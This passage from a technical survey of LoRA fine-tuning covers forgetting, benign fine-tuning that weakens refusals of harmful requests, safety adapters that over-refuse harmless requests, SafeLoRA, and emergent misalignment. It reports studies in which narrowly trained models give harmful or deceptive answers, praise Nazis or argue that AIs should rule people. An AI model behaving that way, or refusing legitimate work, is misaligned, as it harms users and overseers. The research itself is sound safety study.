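LoRA improved F1 by 0.08 to 0.12 with every prompt that asked for reasoning, and lowered it by 0.02 on average with the one that didn't. With that prompt, F1 fell by about 0.05 in two of the models, stayed the same in one and improved in another.

A changed default answer can't explain the drop in those two models, which both already favoured "contradiction". Their recall and overall accuracy imply that accuracy on statements that do follow from the report fell from 41% to 32% in one model and from 38% to 31% in the other. If the models had simply output "contradiction" more often, their accuracy on true contradictions should have risen, but it stayed at about 73% and 84%.

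LoRA also increased the share of answers that ended with a valid label, from 75–88% to at least 97% with the symbolic prompt. Better formatting may account for part of that prompt's large gain. It explains little of the gain with step-by-step reasoning, where at least 95% of answers were valid before LoRA.

Jullien and colleagues attribute the performance loss with the direct prompt to the lack of intermediate reasoning in the training answers. But the prompt and the training answers changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how one adapter would perform under different prompts. They also used the same learning rate throughout, which may have suited the longer answers better.

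The benefits mostly carried over to two other clinical tests, where F1 improved in 24 of 32 combinations of model, prompt and test. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 0.03, but its tables include a drop of 0.06.

### A reason that comes after the verdict

Training on longer answers can help even when the extra text comes after the decision. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One version wrote only the verdict. Another learned to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict, from examples that a larger model had written after seeing the correct label. Because the model gave its verdict first, the reason could affect the verdict only through training.

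Adding the reason raised LoRA's balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. Full fine-tuning improved less, from 81.3% to 82.6%, which closed the gap between the two methods. To find out why the reason helped, the researchers trained further LoRA adapters with substitutes for it:

| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% |
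| A reason written for some other prompt | 80.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same verdict | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

Length alone therefore didn't help, and about 40% of the gain depended on the reason matching the prompt. The experiment also shows that loss can be misleading when training answers differ. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, and those tokens then added almost nothing to the loss. It couldn't predict reasons borrowed from other prompts, so the loss on them stayed near 1.55, yet training on them produced better classifiers than training on the fixed sentence.

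The four-point gain may be an overestimate, because halving the learning rate improved the verdict-only adapter by 1.7 points and the researchers didn't retrain the other adapter at that rate.

Training on reasons had a much larger effect on a different test, which used harmless prompts that look dangerous. The verdict-only LoRA model flagged 66% of them as unsafe, and the model trained on reasons flagged 29%. An untuned model about 20 times larger flagged less than 3%, although it scored lower than both on the original test. Writing the prompts in capitals lowered the trained models' accuracy by 8 to 23 points, and in one comparison LoRA moved from behind full fine-tuning to ahead of it.

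### An unstable training run

Sometimes a score falls because the training itself failed. Hacioglu and colleagues built a model that picks out details such as dates and names from recorded calls. It joins a speech recogniser to Llama 3.2 1B through a connecting network that turns sound into input the language model can use. (They call this network a modality adapter, but it isn't a LoRA adapter.)

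They first trained only the connector, then tried training it together with a LoRA adapter on the language model. With three types of connector, adding LoRA raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.26. With the largest connector, a transformer with 67 million parameters, it lowered F1 from 0.742 to 0.550.

The cause appears to be unstable training. The training loss had large spikes early on, and the model settled in a poor solution. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start brought F1 back up to 0.748, and lowering the maximum rate brought it to 0.724. These are single runs, so the difference between 0.742 and 0.748 means little, but the recovery from 0.550 is far larger than the usual variation. Unlike in the TinyLlama experiment, the problem was clearly visible in the loss curve.

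### Has the model lost the knowledge or just access to it?

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still have the information needed to produce it. One way to test this is to reverse the change in format without teaching the answers again. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024). They trained the models on Alpaca for ten passes, saving versions along the way, and then trained each version on ordinary web text, using about as many tokens as one pass through Alpaca. To avoid teaching the models anything new, they chose text that Llama already predicted well.

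The web text brought the early versions back to about their original scores on general-knowledge tests, or slightly above them. Zhang and colleagues call this pseudo forgetting, because the model had shifted towards a new style of text but kept its knowledge. After about four passes for the 7B model and two for the 13B model, the web text no longer restored the original scores, which they call actual forgetting. They cite 2023 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who had already argued that fine-tuning suppresses abilities outside the new data.

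Recovery after training on text that doesn't contain the answers is good evidence that the knowledge survived, though nobody can be sure that the web text contained none of the tested facts. A failure to recover is less informative, because the knowledge could be gone or the model could have changed too much for one pass of web text to restore it.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

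To test for recovery, they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't include the tested answers, so the model couldn't relearn them from it. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions saved in the first 150 steps, and to 96% even for the version from the end of training.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first steps mostly undo what the model had learned about using its knowledge for the task. Freezing the lower layers raised accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44% without replaying old data, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a way to detect this kind of forgetting during training.

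### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how training on new facts could hide old ones and later reveal them again. In their simplified model, each fact has a key k, which represents the question, and a matrix W turns it into an internal state h = Wk. The keys share a common part μ, because questions of the same kind have similar wording, and each also has a part e of its own:

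k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The individual parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so the dot product of two keys is about α. A training step with learning rate η therefore changes the state of every old fact by approximately

Δh ≈ −ηα × (average gradient on the new facts)

The same shift affects all the old facts. Suppose the model gives the correct old answer "Boston" a score of 5, other old answers at most 3 and every new answer 1. If the shift adds 6 to every new answer, each scores 7 and outranks "Boston". But "Boston" still ranks first among the old answers, so the model chooses it again once the shift is removed.

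Training can remove the shift without a separate fix because the network normalises each internal state, rescaling it to a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the state that identifies each fact. This doesn't matter at first, when the model hasn't learned the new facts individually. Once it has, the shift interferes with the new facts too, and further training reduces it. But smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause slow, lasting forgetting.

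Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B. When they trained it on facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, its recall of facts it could already recall before training collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When they trained it on the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts didn't recover. They suggest that the shared shift remained useful in that case because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer. This explanation is less certain than the result, since the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

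They then removed the strongest singular direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also erased some of the new facts. But once the model had learned part of the new set, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model did when its accuracy on new facts was the same, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

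These recovery experiments changed a model's ordinary weights and did not use LoRA adapters. A shared shift needs only one direction in a matrix, so even a rank-1 adapter could in principle cause it. Switching the adapter off would restore the old answers whether or not such a shift had occurred, so it wouldn't be a useful test. A better test would keep the adapter on, train briefly on some old questions and then ask different old questions.

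## Ordinary training data can weaken refusals of harmful requests

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless, everyday instructions often makes it comply with more harmful requests. Its internal states still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model has probably not lost the ability to distinguish them. The size of the reported increase depends on which requests researchers use and how they judge the answers. Some adapters instead make a model refuse harmless requests.

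### The first results with harmless data

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for fraud or violence. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether customers could accidentally undo some of this training by fine-tuning on benign data, which neither contains nor asks for harmful content. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with full fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers could choose only the number of passes through the data.

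After one pass, each model answered 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that got a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
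| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened Llama-2's refusals more. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others, a difference that a single average would hide.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations but did not test them. The model might forget its safety training, or training purely for helpfulness might upset the balance between helping and refusing. The damage here was unintended, unlike when people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. It also differs from emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples of a narrow task changes a model's behaviour well beyond that task.

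### Eight chat models and five datasets

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide much more evidence about LoRA in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained rank-16 adapters for the attention matrices of eight chat models on each of five datasets, with 1,600 examples per run. Three of the datasets contain instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca), and two contain specific tasks (mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA). They repeated every run with three random seeds, which gave 120 LoRA models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the chat models on the instruction datasets, which gave another 18 models.

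Each model received 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether it complied with each one. The table gives harmful compliance, the percentage of these requests that a model answered instead of refusing or deflecting. The figures after training are averages over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
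| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 1 | 79 | 69 | 79 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3 | 47 | 47 | 62 | – | – |

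Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. (They treat Qwen3-30B-A3B separately because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.) Dolly weakened refusal in 18 of 21 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, and MedQA never did.

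A plausible reason for the difference is that instruction datasets train a model to start helping immediately with all kinds of requests, while a mathematics problem looks nothing like a request for help with a crime. But this doesn't explain why GSM8K weakened OLMo-2-13B's refusals so much. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier studies have also linked weakened refusals to benign examples that resemble harmful ones, outliers in the data, and how similar the new data is to the model's safety-training data. They still consider it an open question which data weaken a model's refusals.

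The results also varied with the random seed. Three Qwen3-14B models fine-tuned on Code-Alpaca, differing only in their seed, complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests. The spread between seeds was larger, at 31 percentage points, for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly. A single safe run is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe is safe.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in every comparison. Its learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's, which matches the ratio Schulman found between the best rates for the two methods, so a badly matched rate probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the study did not measure how well each model had learned the instructions. LoRA may have preserved more refusals partly because it learned less.

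### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

If fine-tuning had erased the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the two kinds should look more alike inside the model. Cao and colleagues tested this with frozen probes:

1. They gave the starting model 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, after each layer. They did this at the last token of the request and again at the last token before the answer. These are different tokens because chat software adds a few tokens after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn.
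2. For each layer and position, they fitted a linear probe, which computes a score w·h + b from the internal state h. They chose w and b so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low.
3. They froze w and b.
4. They ran 288 new requests of each kind through the starting model and every fine-tuned model, and scored them all with the frozen probes.
5. They divided the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores by the spread of the scores within each group. Retention is this separation in the fine-tuned model divided by the separation in the starting model.

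Suppose harmful requests score 10 on average in the starting model and harmless ones score 0, with a spread of 2. The separation is 10/2 = 5. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 5.2 and raises the spread to 2.6, the separation falls to 5.2/2.6 = 2, and retention is 2/5 = 0.4.

A frozen probe tests whether a fine-tuned model still represents the distinction in the same way, whereas a probe refitted to each model could find the distinction even if its representation had changed.

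At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, median retention was 0.87 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that had not. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved. Retention at that token was lower in models whose harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87), and the requests a model complied with had moved furthest.

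A simplified example shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Suppose a model computes a signal at the end of each request, 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and refuses if 4 × signal − 2 is above zero. A harmful request gives 2, so the model refuses, and a harmless one gives −2. If fine-tuning lowers the 4 to 1.5, a harmful request gives −0.5 and the model complies. The signal and the result for harmless requests stay the same.

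### What the probes leave open

The results rule out the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, which is that fine-tuning erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, at least for these models and requests. They don't show that the model uses the distinction the probe detects, because a model can carry information that doesn't affect its answers.

They also don't show that the change before the answer causes the model to comply. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last token before it, so a model about to write "1." instead of "I can't" must already be in a different state at that token. The probe at that token may only detect how likely the model is to refuse. In the starting models, it flagged 47 to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6%.

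Further checks give a more detailed picture. The table shows median retention for models whose refusals weakened and for those that kept them.

| Probe | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | Before answer, weakened | Before answer, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Same probe, requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
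| Harmfulness probe refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Retention also fell at the token before the answer for the length probe, which is unrelated to harm, so fine-tuning changes the representation at that token in general. But the change in the harmfulness probe was much more closely tied to refusal. Refitting the probe recovered part of the loss, which suggests that some of the information had moved instead of disappearing.

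The second row gives the main reason to doubt that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives intact. In the main test, the two kinds of request came from different collections, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise the collection. On requests from other collections, the probes were less accurate even in the starting models, and the fine-tuned models with weakened refusals kept only 84% of the separation, measured at the end of the request.

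Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, describe the loss of refusals as damage to the internal directions that produce them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that harmful requests activated these directions less as fine-tuning went on, and that the directions also moved. They measured this during training on harmful examples, so the findings may not apply to benign data. Their account is still compatible with the probe results, because Cao and colleagues also found that a standard measure of the refusal direction lost more than half of its separation when refusals weakened.

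Asif and Amiri propose a penalty on changes along the refusal directions:

penalty = average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h and h′ are the internal state before and after the fine-tuned correction, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. The model can still learn by changing its state in other directions. They report that their method kept harmful compliance close to the starting model's level, but it trains corrections to the internal states directly and does not use LoRA.

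### How the judge and the benchmark change the result

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca and on four tasks with answers that a program can check. After each of five passes through the training data, the models answered 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. Another model, Llama Guard 3, then classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

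Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and fell later. By the last pass, only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before, and Qwen3-4B was less harmful.

This may partly explain why Cao and colleagues found more damage. Their runs used 1,600 examples, a fraction of one pass through any of their datasets, so they measured the models when the damage tends to be greatest. But the two studies also used different judges and requests.

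A model may become less harmful later in training without regaining its refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained for more passes over the data, harmfulness did not keep rising, and they suggested that overfitted models had become worse at answering harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unclear.

Overfitting can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The training answers for the ARC science questions are single letters, and after training on them, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Reported harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the Qwen3-4B version that did best on ARC, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B, but these increases are unreliable evidence of weaker refusals.

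Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their judge a separate label for incoherent answers. A second judge also assessed whether the model had complied, and it agreed with the first on 98.7% of the answers after LoRA and 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which produced less fluent text. No people checked the labels, so both judges could have made the same mistakes.

Two accurate judges can give different results if they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a judge that measures compliance instead of harmfulness. After training on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe information, such as an explanation of the risks. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and last passes, while compliance rose overall.

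The choice of benchmark can also determine whether the same adapter appears to make a model safer or more dangerous. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored much lower for harmfulness than before on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests covering 44 kinds of risk, but higher than before on a set of requests selected for clearly harmful intent.

Cao and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Training on instructions made it stop reasoning almost entirely, so the judge was comparing direct answers with answers that followed a long chain of reasoning. The researchers therefore left this model out of their conclusions about refusals.

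### Benign training that made models safer

Llama Guard judged 27.0% of Qwen3-4B's original answers harmful, so the model had more room to improve than the others. In the versions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected for the best task accuracy, the harmful share fell to 8.5% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and to 14.2% after fine-tuning on science questions with worked reasoning. Gemma-3-12B also became slightly safer after fine-tuning on MedQA, with harmful compliance falling from 7% to 3%.

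Ordinary training data can make a model comply less with one kind of harmful request and more with others. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained control adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on stories and advice about careful work, with no content about values, and tested the model on four kinds of disguised harmful request. The control adapters lowered compliance with one kind by 19 to 24 points and raised it with the other three, by up to 44 points.

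### Adapters that refuse too much

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data can limit how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the share of its answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 refusal examples to Alpaca reduced that to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 worked no better.

Training on refusals alone makes models refuse harmless requests too. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes LoRA adapters trained on about 700 refusals each, for six models and five categories of harm. The resulting models refused 93 to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones. All of these adapters would have scored well on a test that included only harmful requests.

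*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off when training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to between 2.1 and 3.1%. But the refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% for harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% for plain harmless prompts. A control adapter trained without the adversarial data raised refusals of the jailbreak-like prompts by only 8 to 10 points and barely changed those of plain prompts, so most of the extra refusals came from the adversarial data rather than from LoRA itself.

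Safety training can also damage skills that seem to have little to do with safety. Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters on stories and conversations in which an AI follows a written set of ethical principles. The adapters lowered compliance with the four kinds of disguised harmful request by 20 to 54 points, but they also lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, from 45.8% to 19–24%.

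The researchers subtracted the control adapter from the safety adapter to remove unwanted side effects. The resulting adapter still lowered BigCodeBench scores by 19 to 22 points. When they trained the adapters on the chat version of Qwen instead of the version before chat training, scores fell further, and the model often refused the programming tasks.

### SafeLoRA: changing the update after training

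SafeLoRA tries to restore refusals by editing a finished adapter, without any further training or safety data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between the chat version of a model and its pretrained version, one weight matrix at a time:

V = W_chat − W_pretrained

They assume that V captures the directions that matter for safe behaviour. They then use it to transform the adapter's update, ΔW = γBA:

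ΔW_new = CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. For each layer, SafeLoRA measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW and replaces the update only if the similarity is below a chosen threshold. It keeps the other layers' updates unchanged to preserve what the adapter has learned.

The singular value decomposition of V shows that C multiplies the part of the update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's strength in that direction. Suppose V has two directions with strengths 3 and 1, so ‖V‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16. The multipliers are 9/3.16 ≈ 2.85 and 1/3.16 ≈ 0.32. An update with equal parts, (1, 1), becomes (2.85, 0.32), and the cosine similarity between the original and the result is 0.78. SafeLoRA would replace the original with the result at a threshold of 0.8, but keep the original at 0.7.

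SafeLoRA therefore favours directions that chat training changed strongly. But chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so V includes changes unrelated to safety. If ‖V‖ is below 1, every multiplier is also below 1 and the whole update shrinks, so part of the benefit could come from weakening the adapter.

With SafeLoRA, Hsu and colleagues got a good balance by changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat with SafeLoRA had an average harmfulness score of 1.05 out of 5, the same score Qi and colleagues measured before fine-tuning.

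Vishnubhotla and colleagues got more mixed results. They chose the LoRA version with the best task accuracy and two SafeLoRA versions, one for its accuracy and one for its low harmfulness. The table gives some of their results in percent.

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA for accuracy: accuracy | SafeLoRA for accuracy: harmful | SafeLoRA for safety: accuracy | SafeLoRA for safety: harmful |
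|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 | 67.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4 | 10.8 | 47.4 | 8.3 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 6.9 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 | 67.8 | 6.6 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, SafeLoRA more than halved harmfulness and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Reducing harmfulness by another 0.7 points lowered accuracy by 18 more points, leaving it only slightly above the model's starting score of 45.9%. SafeLoRA reduced harmfulness and raised accuracy for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but did the opposite for Qwen3-8B on the science questions.

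The comparison also favors SafeLoRA, because the researchers could pick its safest version from many ranks, layers and passes, but picked the ordinary LoRA version for accuracy alone. One from a different pass might have been just as safe.

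## Narrow bad examples can change behaviour everywhere

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer can start giving harmful answers to innocent questions about other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Unlike the weakened refusals described in the previous section, it occurs when nobody asks the model for anything harmful. LoRA can cause it, even with a single rank-1 adapter. How often it happens depends heavily on the model, the training data and how researchers score the answers. The cause is still in dispute.

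### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), some answers contained dangerous advice, praise for Nazis or arguments that AIs should rule people.

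The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from only eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose these questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers before the training.

A comparison model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Emergent misalignment is also more than a loss of refusals. A second comparison model, trained to comply with harmful requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model, which still refused at least one openly dangerous request.

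The amount of training data also affected misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on 500 different examples showed little of it, while those trained on 6,000 showed a lot.

Betley and colleagues also trained open models using LoRA at rank 32 with α = 64. The GPT-4o results are not evidence about LoRA in particular, because outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service, which may or may not use LoRA.

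### A single rank-1 adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the original work, and that the answers were more coherent. The two figures come from different models, so the new training data may not explain the whole difference.

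Turner and colleagues found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it. At rank 1, A has a single row, a, and B has a single column, b, so the adapter's correction to an input x is

γ(a·x)b

A rank-1 adapter pushes every input along the same direction b, by an amount that depends on a·x. This limits it to one kind of change, but that change can affect any subject on which a·x isn't close to zero.

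Here is an invented example. Suppose two numbers describe a prompt: how strongly it asks for help, and how much it concerns money. A financial question is (3, 1) and a medical question is (3, 0). The training data contains only financial questions, and fitting it requires a·x = 3. Several choices of a would work:

| a | Push on financial questions | Push on medical questions | Length of a |
|---|---|---|---|
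| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 3 | 2.7 | 0.95 |

All three choices fit the training data equally well, but only the second leaves medical answers unchanged, and it needs weights about three times as large. Gradient descent changes a by adding multiples of the training inputs, so if a starts near zero, it ends up at the third choice. Medical questions then get 90% of the push. A higher rank wouldn't fix this, because the training data still wouldn't penalise changes to medical answers.

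In a real model, later layers could respond to a push along b on some subjects but not on others, so the example shows only that a rank-1 update can have broad effects.

### A general disposition or lost safety training?

One proposed cause is that the model has already learned from its pretraining text what careless or malicious answers look like in general. Fine-tuning can fit every bad example by strengthening that general disposition, while a narrow rule would also have to specify when to apply it. Quanta Magazine describes supporting evidence from OpenAI, where researchers found that fine-tuning on insecure code or incorrect medical advice amplified a "misaligned persona" that the model had learned in pretraining.

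*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues which found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a safer solution by training LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. If some schedules led to a narrower solution, those runs should have given safer answers on other topics at the same or lower training loss. The researchers found no meaningful difference. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find, but they tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset.

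A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, and that the bad content matters less than it seems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by training LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on odd but harmless data. One dataset contained unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other contained correct answers themed around bodily waste. Of the coherent answers to the eight original questions, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the first dataset and 4.5% after training on the second. Another team reported a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately insecure code. A rate of around 5% is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything from the bad content.

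Larger effects are harder to explain this way. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained LoRA adapters on 13 datasets of bad answers. For 12 of them, they also trained control adapters with the same prompts and settings but good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers must have caused most of the misalignment in the adapters trained on them.

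Zhang and colleagues found signs that both explanations may be partly right. They collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

The misalignment is also less general than it would be if it came from a single disposition. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built datasets of bad answers for all twelve combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising). They trained LoRA adapters for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one combination at a time and tested each model on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. On tutoring questions,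 for example, models trained on bad tutoring gave far more misaligned answers than models trained on bad critiques, whatever the subject.

Some tasks leave less room for a harmful answer. A summary, for example, has to follow its source. This can't fully explain the pattern, because misalignment on a given task was usually highest when the training data used that same task. The models seem to have learned something like a bad way of doing a particular task, which is broader than a rule about medicine but narrower than a general disposition to do harm.

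### Some models barely change

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters for 12 open models on insecure code, and matching adapters on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model rated the completions. A model counted as affected if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected in both training runs, and three more were affected in one of two.

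Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally affected more. The correlation with size was 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on medical data. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the pattern may appear only when much larger models are included.

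Domingues and colleagues tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate goes from r to r′, they report the change as a share of the room it had to increase:

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Capability is the percentage-point change in the average score on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following.

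| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.2 |

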